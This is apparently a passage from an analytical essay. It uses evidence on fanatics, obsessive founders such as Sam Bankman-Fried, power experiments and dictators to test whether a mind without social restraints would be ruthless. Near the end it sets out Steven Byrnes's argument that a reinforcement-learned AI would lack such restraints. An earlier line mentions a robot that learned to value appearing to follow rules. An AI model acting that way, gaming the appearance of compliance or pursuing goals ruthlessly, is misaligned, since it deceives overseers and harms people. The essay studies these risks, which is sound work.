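People who leave extremist movements provide a partial test of Althaus's claim. John Horgan, a psychologist who studies terrorism, distinguishes disengagement (giving up violence) from deradicalisation (giving up the beliefs behind it). Many people do the first without the second. Mary Beth Altier and colleagues analysed autobiographical accounts by former terrorists and found that disillusionment with a group's strategy, leaders or conduct was a more common reason for leaving than loss of belief in its ideology. This gives Althaus some support, because someone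 who quits over a corrupt commander may still share the group's goals.

Other people do reject their old values. Pete Simi and colleagues interviewed former American white supremacists, some of whom still had flashes of hatred that they did not want and could not fully control. If these people had endorsed white supremacy on reflection, we would expect their conviction to have outlasted the feelings.

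We can't tell from either study how often fanatics change their minds. People who write memoirs or agree to long interviews may differ from those who leave quietly, and people who never leave don't appear in such studies.

The reasons people leave are also less encouraging than the fact that they do. They leave because they see plans fail, fall out with their leaders or get to know someone they were supposed to hate. A long reflection might offer only arguments instead of such experiences. A fanatic in control of a very powerful AI could avoid most of these experiences, since his plans would succeed and nobody could contradict him.

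An optimist could reply that fanatical values usually rest on factual claims. If a Nazi came to see that his racial theories were false, he would lose his stated reason for wanting to kill anyone. Losing the theory would help if it was why he hated Jews, but if he adopted it to justify hating them, he would probably find another one. Althaus may be right about some fanatics and wrong about others, depending on whether the theory or the hatred came first, and a fanatic is unlikely to know which did.

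### Which brakes does a zealot still have?

Of the things that normally restrain people's pursuit of a goal, fanatics most clearly lack competing desires, and they often lack a point at which they have enough. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* observes that selfish desires are eventually satisfied, so most people would be content with "only a galaxy or two". A moral cause can always use more resources. Non-fanatics can also have goals with no natural stopping point, such as ending all suffering, but other people's claims still limit what they will do to achieve them.

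Fanatics still care about others, but about fewer people. A man who feels nothing for his enemies may risk his life to carry a wounded comrade, and may have taken up arms to avenge people he loved. Jeremy Bentham wrote that conscience never stops fanaticism, "for it has pressed conscience into service." In a secret speech in 1943, Heinrich Himmler praised SS officers for carrying out mass murder and, as he saw it, remaining decent. He treated overcoming horror at the killing as a virtue, which assumes that his listeners, unlike psychopaths, had felt some horror to overcome.

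Fanatics' wish for approval seems to be fully intact. Whether this wish makes people safe by keeping them within social norms, as Byrnes expects, depends on whose approval they want. Members of a fanatical movement may try to outdo one another in loyalty, as in the Reign of Terror during the French Revolution or Mao's Cultural Revolution, until anyone who suggests a milder punishment looks like a traitor. A psychopath who didn't care what his comrades thought would be less likely to be drawn into this competition.

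Fanatics' fear of punishment is harder to judge. The threat of prison or death means little to someone who has decided to die, but a believer may be terrified of hell. Such a person still fears punishment, and may kill because he fears God more than the police.

Zealots usually need good impulse control, since a plot that takes two years requires people who can keep a secret and turn up on time. This is the biggest practical difference between them and the patients with frontal injuries. When zealots plan badly, it is often because they are certain of something false. ISIS wasted resources defending Dabiq, a town of no strategic importance, because a prophecy named it as the site of a final battle.

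External constraints still limit fanatics, who tend to confront them directly. When ISIS began its campaign in 2014, it had a budget of perhaps $2 billion, while the United States, which supported its opponents, spent hundreds of billions on its armed forces. Fanatics also struggle to form alliances, because they regard most possible allies as evil.

Fanatics are better evidence than brain-injured patients that one goal can dominate a mind without ruining its ability to plan. They are much weaker evidence about a mind without inhibitions, because their devotion depends on many ordinary social motives. Most would have had little reason to join their cause if they hadn't wanted to belong, gain respect or avenge people.

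## What does obsession do for founders, and what does it cost?

Some company founders give up most of an ordinary life for a product, much as zealots often do for a cause. Psychologists who measure obsession have found less benefit in it than popular accounts of famous founders imply. Those accounts suggest that obsession made the founders succeed, and someone who expects a single-minded AI to be formidable could cite them as evidence.

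### Two kinds of passion

The most widely used theory comes from the psychologist Robert Vallerand, who defines passion in *The role of passion in sustainable psychological well-being* as a strong inclination towards an activity that people like, find important and see as part of who they are. He distinguishes harmonious passion, in which a person has freely made the activity part of her identity and it fits in with the rest of her life, from obsessive passion, in which she also loves the activity but feels unable to control the urge to do it, and it crowds out other things. A founder with a harmonious passion can leave the office for her daughter's birthday and enjoy the party. If her passion is obsessive, she may go to the party but spend it checking sales figures on her phone.

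Researchers measure both types with a questionnaire called the Passion Scale. For example, the statement "this passionate activity reflects the qualities I like about myself" counts towards harmonious passion, while one about having difficulty controlling the urge to do the activity counts towards obsessive passion. Everyone gets a score for each type, and people who score high on one often score high on the other.

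Curran, Hill and colleagues (2015), in *The psychology of passion*, trace obsessive passion to surroundings in which a person's acceptance or self-worth depends on the activity. She then feels compelled to keep going, partly to prove herself and win approval. If this is right, the wish for approval that Byrnes considers so important is one of the things driving obsessive founders.

Obsessive passion is very different from obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). A man with OCD might have a recurring fear that he has left the gas on, and check the stove thirty times to relieve it. He would usually be glad to lose the urge. An obsessive founder wants her company to succeed, and might well refuse a pill that made her care less about it. OCD therefore tells us little about single-minded goal pursuit, because the compulsion gets in the way of what the person wants.

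Work addiction is more closely related to obsessive passion, but *Perceived role isolation and work addiction risk among entrepreneurs* treats it as a separate condition. The paper defines it by symptoms like those of other addictions, whereas obsessive passion requires that the person value the work.

### Longer hours, more worry

Curran and colleagues pooled 94 studies of people's passions for work, study, sport and other activities. These are some of the average correlations:

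| Outcome | Harmonious passion | Obsessive passion |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per week | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Deliberate practice | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Concentration | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Conflict with the rest of life | −0.16 | 0.32 |
| Rumination | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Burnout | −0.53 | 0.13 |

Obsessive people put in more hours, but they don't seem to do more of the effortful practice that improves a skill. They also concentrate less well than people with a harmonious passion, who love their work but can also stop working. Both types of passion are linked to better performance, but Curran and colleagues note that the link is typically weaker for obsessive passion. So obsession seems to make people persistent without giving them an obvious advantage over people with a harmonious passion.

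The average correlation between obsessive passion and burnout was 0.13, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and results varied widely between studies. *Perceived stress and harmonious passion*, a study of entrepreneurs, cites research that linked obsessive passion to burnout among teachers in Spain and Pakistan. But *Stress and passion predict burnout in regular exercisers* found almost no correlation with overall burnout (0.06) and only a small one with exhaustion (0.19). This difference may be because exercisers can skip a session more easily than teachers can miss a day of work.

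Almost all of these correlations come from surveys taken at a single point in time, so they can't show that obsession causes the worry or the long hours. A founder whose company is about to run out of money will work late and lie awake thinking about it, whatever kind of passion she has.

Researchers know much less about whether obsession leads people to break rules. Curran and colleagues left out effects on other people because there were too few studies to pool. In 2013 Julien Bureau, Vallerand and colleagues published surveys of paintball players and other athletes. Obsessive passion was associated with an arrogant kind of pride, which was associated with less moral behaviour. This fits the idea of motivational imbalance, in which one dominant need weakens the others, but it is weak evidence about whether obsessed founders are more likely to defraud investors.

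### What are founders like?

In the largest study of founders' personalities, *The impact of founder personalities on startup success*, McCarthy, Gong and colleagues (2023) used software to estimate founders' personalities from their Twitter posts, and compared the results with the outcomes of 21,187 start-ups. They counted a start-up as successful if it was bought by another company, bought another company, or went public. About 16% met this standard.

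Founders were more adventurous (they liked variety and starting new things), more active and less modest than employees. A program could tell the two groups apart about 82% of the time from personality scores alone. The task was easier because the researchers deliberately chose employees in occupations that hardly ever produce founders. A technology founder promoting her product probably writes differently from a zoologist or a detective, even if they have similar temperaments.

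McCarthy and colleagues argue that personality is stable in adulthood, so it must affect success rather than result from it. But they measured personality through language, and they acknowledge that events such as a business failure can change how entrepreneurs write online. A founder who has just sold her company for $50 million, for example, has less reason to sound modest. The study supports the claim that founders come across differently from other people, but not that a particular trait made their companies succeed. They also did not measure obsessive passion.

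The study offers a hint about callousness, since successful teams tended to score higher on agreeableness, which includes altruism and sympathy. However, it used the score of each team's most agreeable founder, and a larger team is more likely to include someone very agreeable. Larger teams also did better for other reasons, such as having more contacts, and companies with three or more founders were more than twice as likely to succeed as those with one. Team size may therefore explain part of the link between agreeableness and success.

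Levine and Rubinstein (2016), in *Smart and Illicit*, studied people's past behavior rather than their writing. They used a survey that has followed 12,686 Americans since 1979, when they were 15 to 22. In 1980 the participants answered 20 questions on topics such as shoplifting, fighting, drug dealing and trouble with the police. Levine and Rubinstein treated those who later ran an incorporated business as entrepreneurs, because people who plan large, risky investments have more reason to incorporate.

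These business owners were twice as likely as salaried workers to report having taken something by force when they were young. Rule-breaking was associated with success mainly among people with high ability. People who had broken rules and scored well on an aptitude test had larger increases in earnings when they started running an incorporated business. In unincorporated businesses, such as a one-person carpentry business, the same combination was associated with lower earnings.

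Studies of psychopathy left open whether callousness helps people who are also very able. Levine and Rubinstein come close to testing this, but they measured rule-breaking, and a teenager can use drugs or gamble without being callous. The overall difference was also small, with business owners scoring an average of 0.2 standard deviations higher on rule-breaking than salaried workers. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen owner would outscore a randomly chosen salaried worker about 56% of the time.

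The owners also tended to come from richer and better-educated families, which may have protected some of them from the consequences of an arrest. Few of them resemble the founders in biographies, since the median incorporated business had two employees. Levine and Rubinstein don't claim that rule-breaking causes success.

### Double or nothing

Sam Bankman-Fried is an unusually useful case because he explained his attitude to risk in public before his company collapsed. He founded FTX, an exchange where customers bought and stored cryptocurrency, and Alameda Research, a firm that traded it. He said he wanted to get rich so he could give the money away, and he was a utilitarian, meaning he judged actions by their total effect on everyone's welfare.

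In January 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Bankman-Fried for the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*. Cowen asked whether a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, which means valuing a gamble at its average outcome, no matter how uncertain the result is. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt strongly about it. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) reprints this exchange.

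Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play it, and keep playing double or nothing. Bankman-Fried wanted to be sure that the second Earth would double the value, but he accepted the bet as a pure hypothetical. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

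Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02. After *n* rounds the expected number is 1.02^*n*, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51^*n*:

| Rounds | Earths if every bet wins | Chance of winning every bet | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.5% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.12% | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.00014% | 1.49 |

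The average rises because a tiny chance of an enormous number of Earths outweighs the near certainty of having none. Someone who cares only about the average never has a reason to stop, and if he never stops, he is certain to lose everything.

Most people would stop betting because of diminishing returns, which section 1 grouped with satiation. Someone who values *x* Earths at log(*x*) would refuse even the first bet, because the logarithm falls without limit as *x* approaches zero. If he could stake part of his money at the same odds, he would risk only 2% of it on each bet.

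*Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* explains why a donor might have reason to take more risk than someone who wants money for himself. Suppose someone can have $1 billion for certain or a 10% chance of $15 billion. The gamble is worth $1.5 billion on average, but anyone who wanted the money for himself should take the sure billion, because he would soon run out of useful things to buy. A donor can keep helping more people, so the gamble may be better for him.

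This reasoning works well for a small donor, since other people will fund the cause if he loses. It works less well for someone who provides much of a cause's money, because the best projects get funded first and later ones do less good. It doesn't justify Cowen's bet, where a loss would leave nobody to try again, unless one is risk-neutral about everyone's survival. If Bankman-Fried's altruism was sincere, it made him more willing to take large risks than ordinary greed would have.

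### The fraud and the appeals

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a Manhattan jury convicted Bankman-Fried a year later on two counts of fraud and five of conspiracy. According to Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal*, the court found that customers lost more than $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and Alameda's lenders $1.3 billion. Three of his closest deputies pleaded guilty and testified that he had told them to use customers' deposits to cover Alameda's losses. Bankman-Fried testified that he had made mistakes but never stolen anything. In March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion.

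On 12 June 2026 a federal appeals court unanimously upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction and sentence. The Spokesman-Review's *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction* reports that his lawyers had argued Kaplan wrongly kept out evidence that Bankman-Fried believed FTX could pay everyone back. The judges answered that he committed the fraud when he moved customers' deposits to Alameda, whether or not he expected to pay them back.

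On 10 September, Sam Bankman-Fried asked the US Supreme Court to review his case. The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026) quotes his claim in the petition that FTX always had enough assets to repay its customers, and that they have now been repaid with interest. Many customers disagree, because the bankruptcy process valued their cryptocurrency at the low prices of November 2022. Bankman-Fried also argues in the petition that the forfeiture is an unconstitutionally excessive fine. The government's response is due on 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026).

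He has also asked President Trump for a pardon, but Trump said in January that he did not plan to grant one, according to Mediaite's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Crypto Fraud Appeal Denied, Days After His Plea*. Unless one of these efforts succeeds, Bankman-Fried will stay in prison until about 2044.

### Philosophy or ordinary fraud?

Some people think Bankman-Fried's philosophy explains the crime. Kaplan said at sentencing that he was willing to flip a coin over the survival of life on Earth, a remark Cowen reprinted beside the interview. Caroline Ellison, one of the deputies who testified, ran Alameda. She said Bankman-Fried had told her that rules against lying and stealing had no place in his utilitarianism. On this view, he gambled with other people's savings for the same reason he would have accepted Cowen's bet.

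Alternatively, Bankman-Fried may have been an ordinary fraudster with an unusual way of talking. The appeals court found that he had spent customers' money on property, political donations and investments while assuring them that it was safe. Alex Mashinsky, who founded the cryptocurrency lender Celsius, pleaded guilty to fraud, and he had no comparable philosophy. Soon after FTX collapsed, Bankman-Fried seemed to agree in messages to the journalist Kelsey Piper that his talk about ethics had been mostly a front, though he later disputed that reading.

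Risk neutrality doesn't by itself justify stealing. A consistent utilitarian would have to count the harm to customers and to the charities that relied on him if the gamble failed. But risk neutrality might explain why a man with about $20 billion was willing to risk all of it, when more money could hardly have improved his own life.

Even that has a more ordinary explanation. By mid-2022 Alameda had lost a lot of money, and Bankman-Fried could either admit it or cover the losses and hope to win the money back. People with no interest in philosophy often gamble to avoid accepting a loss. So ordinary motives seem enough to explain the fraud, though his philosophy may have made him more comfortable with its size. Kaplan's other explanation was that Bankman-Fried knew he was doing wrong and badly misjudged his chances of getting away with it.

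The case is a warning about consequentialist reasoning whether or not he was sincere. If he was, he talked himself into a huge fraud while trying to do as much good as possible. If he wasn't, the philosophy still let him describe reckless behaviour in respectable terms, and many intelligent people admired him for it.

### Why biographies mislead

Suppose 1,000 founders each make ten double-or-nothing bets with their companies at Cowen's odds. On average, about one of them will end up with a company 1,024 times its original size, and the rest will have nothing. The winner's biographer will truthfully report that he risked everything ten times. Readers may conclude that boldness leads to success, although the other 999 were just as bold.

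Survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that survived some kind of selection, makes obsession look better than it is, because people rarely write biographies of obsessive founders who lose their savings and their marriages. Failure is common even among start-ups that attract investors. McCarthy and colleagues cite a study of 775 such companies in Canada, of which only 35% were still operating seven years later. They also warn that companies that fail early are probably underrepresented in their data.

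Researchers can build the same bias into a questionnaire. *Development and validation of a domain-specific scale of founder characteristics* drew on founders' own stories and identified six characteristics that successful founders shared. These founders scored much higher than corporate managers and aspiring entrepreneurs. But people who started companies and failed might have scored just as high, so we would need to compare them with the successful founders to find out whether the characteristics lead to success.

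Bankman-Fried partly anticipated this problem when he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that people trying to help the world would be overrepresented among "the most and maybe least successful". In early 2022, before FTX collapsed, he looked like strong evidence that they are overrepresented among the most successful.

### What still holds founders back

Obsessive founders have more of the usual restraints on pursuing a goal than their reputation suggests. Their work does crowd out other wants, and many never feel that they have enough. They may find it hard to stop working, but building a company over ten years takes good impulse control in most other respects. The research on passion doesn't show that they lack concern for others, and the wish for approval may contribute to their obsession.

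Founders also depend on other people. Bankman-Fried told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that his job was a mixture of managing projects, hiring, dealing with the media and keeping the company from falling into chaos. If a founder mistreats his staff, the best engineers may leave. If he lies to them, some may eventually testify against him, as Bankman-Fried's deputies did. FTX also needed its customers' trust. When they stopped trusting it in November 2022, they tried to withdraw billions of dollars within days, and the company couldn't pay.

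Wanting to be admired restrains a founder only if his admirers can see what he is doing. Bankman-Fried wanted customers, politicians and philanthropists to think well of him, which gave him reason both to behave well in public and to hide the losses. In this way, he was much like Byrnes's robot, which learned to value being seen following the rules.

Investors can restrain a founder too. In 2017, some of Uber's largest investors pressed its co-founder, Travis Kalanick, to resign as chief executive. But investors can also encourage recklessness. A venture capital fund that owns shares in 50 start-ups can still make a profit if most of them fail and one grows enormously, so its managers may want each founder to take risks that would be foolish for someone with only one company. Some founders also keep enough voting power to overrule all the other shareholders. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority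 of the votes at Meta, so its other shareholders can't remove him.

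## What do people do with power when nobody can stop them?

Even a founder who controls most of his company's votes has to obey the law, and his engineers can resign. Some dictators have escaped both limits. If external limits are what keep ordinary people decent, we would expect anyone who escapes those limits to behave terribly, whatever he was like before.

But people don't become dictators at random, so a cruel dictator may have been cruel before gaining power. Psychologists try to avoid this problem by giving power to people chosen at random.

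### Power in the laboratory

Much of this research tests a theory from *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, 2003). They argued that powerful people have more rewards and more freedom, so they notice opportunities, feel good and act with less inhibition. People with little power face more threats and punishment, so they are more anxious and hold back. If they are right, removing external constraints on a person also weakens some internal ones, such as fear of punishment.

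The largest test so far is *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis led by Tyler Sabey that pooled 813 samples with 269,534 participants. As the theory predicts, power made people bolder and less cautious, though the effect on boldness was larger. Emotions seemed to explain more of the effect on behaviour than thoughts did.

*Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) reports on a review that found powerful people were more likely to help others and speak up, but also more likely to be aggressive or sexually harass someone. Sabey thinks power magnifies whatever is already in a person. If so, what an unchecked ruler does depends heavily on what he was like before he gained power.

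Pooling hundreds of studies doesn't fix the weaknesses they share. Many experimenters only ask people to remember a time when they had power, and participants may guess what the experimenter expects. In a 2006 experiment, Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked people to draw an E on their own foreheads. Those who had just remembered having power were more likely to draw it so that it looked backwards to everyone else. The researchers took this as a sign that power makes people neglect other points of view.

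That result has not replicated well. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, part of a database of replications, lists one replication attempt, which failed. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) reports further attempts, in person and online, with an overall odds ratio of 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.33), where 1 means no effect. Some findings on "power posing" have also failed to replicate. SPSP describes a 2015 replication in which people who stood in expansive poses felt more powerful but did not take more risks or show hormonal changes.

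Lammers and colleagues defend the memory technique by arguing that it works better on people who can easily recall having power. That could explain some of the failures. But remembering power is very different from having it, and real power may have the opposite effect in some ways. *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (Wei and Jiao, 2025) pooled 154 papers and distinguished between holding a powerful position, such as chief executive, and feeling powerful. Feeling powerful made people less inhibited, but holding the position also directly made them more inhibited. Perhaps people in high positions have more to lose and more people watching them.

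### Other people's money

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 162 Swiss business students to be leaders. Each leader decided how much real money he and his anonymous followers would earn. The followers sat in the same room and had no say.

By default a leader got 220 points and each follower 190. He could give up 10 points so that a follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 points and reduce his followers' combined total by 60. Some leaders had a fourth option of taking an extra 150 points and reducing that total by 180. The researchers counted a leader as more powerful if he had three followers instead of one, or four options instead of three.

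Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, later repeated the design with 149 leaders. These are the shares who took extra money at their followers' expense:

| Leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 follower, 3 options | 39% | 24% |
| 3 followers, 3 options | 61% | 26% |
| 1 follower, 4 options | 59% | 53% |
| 3 followers, 4 options | 78% | 47% |

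Having more options made leaders greedier in both experiments, but having more followers did so only in the first. Giurge and colleagues asked the leaders in their experiment about moral dilemmas before they chose, which may have made them more careful.

The first experiment's results have a simpler explanation than that power corrupts. When a leader took the extra 50 points, each follower lost 20 if there were three of them, but a single follower lost 60. Someone who dislikes doing serious harm to any one person would find it easier to take the points from three followers. The fourth option also offered a much bigger prize. A leader who would feel 100 points' worth of guilt about taking anything extra would turn down 50 points and accept 150, without any change in his conscience.

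The followers were equally helpless in all four conditions, so comparing them does not test the effect of removing external restraints, but the results do show how people behave without any. With one follower and three options, 61% of the leaders in the first experiment and 76% in the second did not take the extra money, although nobody could have stopped them or found out who they were.

In a second study, Bendahan and colleagues first asked everyone what a responsible leader would do, and only about 3% said he would take the extra money. The researchers then appointed 168 leaders, who made 15 decisions each. Partway through, some got more followers and, later, the more lucrative option. Among leaders who had not endorsed taking extra money, 47% of those whose power stayed low took none in the last ten decisions, compared with 19% of those who gained power.

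People who scored high on a questionnaire about honesty took less at the start, but they too took more after gaining power. The effect of power was stronger in leaders with more testosterone, though we should be cautious about a hormone result from one study of this size.

These students were never in danger, didn't have to worry that a follower would take their place, and were soon done with the experiment. A dictator has to worry about both his followers and his allies for as long as he lives.

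### Why dictators are not free to do as they like

A dictator needs generals, police chiefs and officials to arrest protesters and collect taxes for him, and people who can do those things can also overthrow him. Svolik (2012), in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, adds that no independent court can enforce agreements between a dictator and his allies. If he breaks a promise to share power, their only remedy is to remove him.

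Svolik counted how dictators lost power between 1946 and 2008, leaving out natural deaths and orderly successions. The cause was clear in 303 cases:

| How the dictator fell | Number |
|---|---|
| Regime insiders removed him | 205 |
| Popular uprising | 32 |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 |
| Assassination | 20 |
| Foreign intervention | 16 |

These figures include only dictators who fell, so we can't use them to estimate how likely a dictator is to fall in a given year. The pattern may also have changed since the Cold War. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz argue in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that coups have become a less common way for dictators to fall, and popular revolts a more common one.

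Even a popular uprising often succeeds because insiders change sides. In December 1989 a crowd turned against the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu at a rally his government had called. He promised higher salaries and then ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. When protests spread and the army refused to keep using force, he lost power within three days, and a firing squad executed him and his wife.

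Dictators spend a lot of effort on staying in power. According to *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022), dictators tend to liberalise when the public is the greater danger and to concentrate power in their own hands when insiders are.

Svolik explains how a few dictators eventually become too strong for their allies to remove. Suppose a general would lose twice as much from a failed coup as he would gain from a successful one. He should join only if the chance of success is above two-thirds. If the dictator takes over the secret police and lowers that chance from 70% to 60% before the generals have agreed on what to do, they have missed their opportunity. The next time the dictator takes power from them, a coup will be even less likely to work.

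Svolik calls rulers who get this far *established autocrats*, and their inner circles rarely overthrow them. A foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, a popular uprising brought down Muammar Gaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke. Such rulers have come closer than any other humans to living without external restraint, but foreign armies, their own subjects and their health still limited them.

The threat of a coup can also make a dictator more violent. If losing power means death, he has a strong reason to kill anyone who might take it from him, even if he doesn't enjoy cruelty. Some of the worst things dictators do are therefore attempts to get rid of whatever could stop them, so we can't treat them as examples of what people do when they have nothing to fear.

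### Stalin, Mao and Mobutu

Joseph Stalin pursued both communism and his own supremacy, and probably saw little difference between them. His biographer Stephen Kotkin argues that he was a sincere Marxist, based partly on the fact that Soviet leaders used the same ideological language in private as in public. In the 1920s Stalin had to outvote his rivals in the party leadership. By 1938 he had destroyed them, and his police had shot nearly 700,000 people in two years, including many leading party members and army commanders. Svolik quotes the historian Oleg Khlevniuk, who writes that after these purges Stalin had "limitless power over the fate of every Soviet official".

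Stalin still needed peasants to grow food. Many of them resisted his campaign to force them onto collective farms, and in March 1930 he blamed overzealous officials and let millions leave. He later resumed the campaign. When Germany invaded in 1941, he withdrew to his country house. Anastas Mikoyan, one of the colleagues who went to fetch him, wrote that Stalin seemed to expect them to arrest him. Historians disagree about how far to trust this account, but if it is accurate, even Stalin did not feel safe from his own ministers.

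Mao Zedong wanted to turn China into a rich and powerful communist country within a few years. During the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, his government moved farmers into huge communes and had them make steel in backyard furnaces, though much of the steel was useless. It also took grain on the basis of wildly exaggerated harvest reports. Estimates of deaths from the famine these policies caused mostly range from about 15 million to 45 million.

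Mao had already silenced many of the people who could have warned him. In 1957 his government punished hundreds of thousands of critics as "rightists". When his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap in a letter in 1959, Mao dismissed him, which made other officials even more reluctant to report bad news. People who can stop a ruler can usually also tell him he is wrong, so when Mao removed the checks on his power he also lost useful information, which made him worse at achieving his own goals.

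Some restraint on Mao returned. By 1962 Liu Shaoqi and other senior leaders had reversed much of the Great Leap Forward, and Mao had criticised himself in front of thousands of officials. A few years later, during the Cultural Revolution, Mao had Liu removed from power and persecuted.

Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) from 1965 to 1997, mainly wanted to be rich and stay in office. He had four politicians publicly hanged in 1966, banned rival parties and kept moving ministers around so that none could build a following. The political scientists Crawford Young and Thomas Turner describe how he ran the state largely through personal patronage. He had to share what he took with people who might otherwise have overthrown him. In the late 1970s he twice needed foreign help against rebels who invaded from Angola. After the Cold War, his Western allies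 had less use for him, and rebels backed by Rwanda and Uganda drove him out.

Mobutu ruined his country's economy, but he killed far fewer people than Stalin or Mao. He had no plan to remake society, whereas they were committed to a cause they could always do more to advance. These cases are evidence against the idea that the most selfish ruler must be the most dangerous. But three rulers can't prove a general rule, and Stalin and Mao controlled much stronger states than Mobutu.

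### How much does one ruler matter?

*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) studies economic growth before and after the deaths of 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. The timing of these deaths should have nothing to do with the economy, so an unusual change in growth afterwards suggests that the leader made a difference. When a leader loses power in other ways, a bad economy may be the reason, so comparing the country before and after can't by itself show how much he mattered.

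They compared average growth in the five years before each death with the five years after, and found that a leader one standard deviation better than average added about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth. For autocrats the figure was 2.1 points, enough to make an economy about 50% larger after 20 years. They detected no effect for democratic leaders.

The effect was especially strong for autocrats who ruled without political parties or a legislature, and disappeared for those whose regimes had parties. So even the fairly weak institutions of a dictatorship may limit what one person can do. But these comparisons split 57 deaths into small groups, and countries without parties probably differ in other ways too.

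Mao is one of Jones and Olken's clearest examples. In the years the data cover, China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under him and by 5.9% a year after he died. Across all 57 leaders' deaths, however, growth was about as likely to fall as to rise, and the average change was almost exactly zero. Autocrats seem to do more good or more harm to the economy depending on who they are, which fits Sabey's view that power magnifies what is already there. But growth is a poor measure of cruelty. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars after leaders died, though wars are too rare for us to learn much from 57 deaths.

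### Character, power or selection?

There are at least three explanations for why so many dictators commit atrocities. They may have been ruthless from the start, power may have made them ruthless, or the struggle for power may have eliminated everyone who wasn't. More than one can be true of the same person. If selection is the main explanation, we can learn little from dictators about what an ordinary person would do without external brakes. If power changes people, we can learn more, but the removal inference assumes that a person stays the same when the brakes are removed, which isn't true of a ruler whom power has changed.

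Selection can have a large effect even if power doesn't change anyone. Suppose 1 in 100 people who enter politics is ruthless, and ruthless people are twice as likely as others to survive each round of a struggle for power. After five rounds, about 24% of the survivors will be ruthless. If ruthless people are only 10% more likely to survive each round, about 1.6% will be. The studies of business leaders found only a slight link between psychopathy and becoming a leader, but ruthlessness is presumably more useful in struggles where the losers may be killed.

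Some people have tried to settle what dictators' characters were like by diagnosing them from a distance. The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm called Stalin a sadist in 1973. The psychologists Frederick Coolidge and Daniel Segal later assessed the North Korean ruler Kim Jong-il for personality disorders using one South Korean expert's answers. The American Psychiatric Association considers it unethical for its members to diagnose a public figure they have not examined. Diagnosing dictators this way is even more problematic because everyone who rates them already knows what they did. If we call a man a psychopath because he ordered massacres, we can't then use his psychopathy to explain the massacres.

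Paranoia is especially hard to judge in a dictator. An ordinary man who thinks his closest colleagues are plotting to kill him probably needs help, but a dictator who thinks so may well be right, judging by Svolik's figures.

Evidence from before a ruler had much power is more useful. Stalin helped organise robberies to fund the Bolsheviks, and when he was sent to secure food supplies in 1918, he had suspected opponents shot. Shortly before a stroke ended his career, Lenin recommended removing Stalin as the party's general secretary. So absolute power did not create Stalin's ruthlessness, though it may have increased it.

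It is harder to tell whether a ruler who gets worse has changed or was only waiting for his chance. An experiment could help by giving leaders more power and then taking it away. A leader who had only been responding to a better opportunity should go straight back to his old choices, while one whom power had changed might keep taking extra money. Bendahan and colleagues gave some leaders more power but never took it away again.

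If power steadily corrupted rulers, we might expect countries to do worse the longer a ruler stayed, and to recover more when he died. Jones and Olken found that time in office did not predict how economic growth changed after a leader's death. This doesn't rule out steady corruption, because a ruler can be in office for years before he becomes an established autocrat, and he can become crueller without harming the economy.

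The best way to test whether the fight for power selects for ruthless people is to look at rulers who never had to fight for it. Bashar al-Assad was an eye doctor in London until 1994, when his older brother, the intended heir, died in a car accident. Their father spent his last years removing Bashar's potential rivals, and Bashar became president of Syria in 2000. After protests began in 2011, his forces bombed cities, tortured prisoners to death and used chemical weapons.

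Assad did not come to power by winning a struggle that rewarded ruthlessness, so selection can't be the whole explanation. But he inherited security chiefs and generals who had prospered under his father, and he faced an uprising that might have killed him. Rebels drove him into exile in Russia in December 2024.

A proper test would compare many heirs with many rulers who seized power and faced equally serious threats. Jones and Olken compared autocrats who took power in coups with those who came to power in other ways, but the results were inconclusive. Hereditary monarchies could supply many more heirs, though most princes grow up expecting to rule, so power may affect them long before they take the throne.

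## Would an advanced AI lack the brakes that psychopaths lack?

Some dictators escape most outside limits, but they keep a human set of drives, and even Stalin may have feared his own ministers. An advanced AI might differ from people in its drives as well. Steven Byrnes expects it to lack the social rewards that restrain almost everyone, and his case rests on four claims:

1. Most people's restraint comes from particular rewards that evolution built into the brain, chiefly for winning approval and for feeling sympathy.
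2. Some sociopaths have these rewards only weakly.
3. An AI that learns by reinforcement will not have them unless its programmers put them in.
4. A capable agent that plans ahead and lacks them will be ruthless by default.

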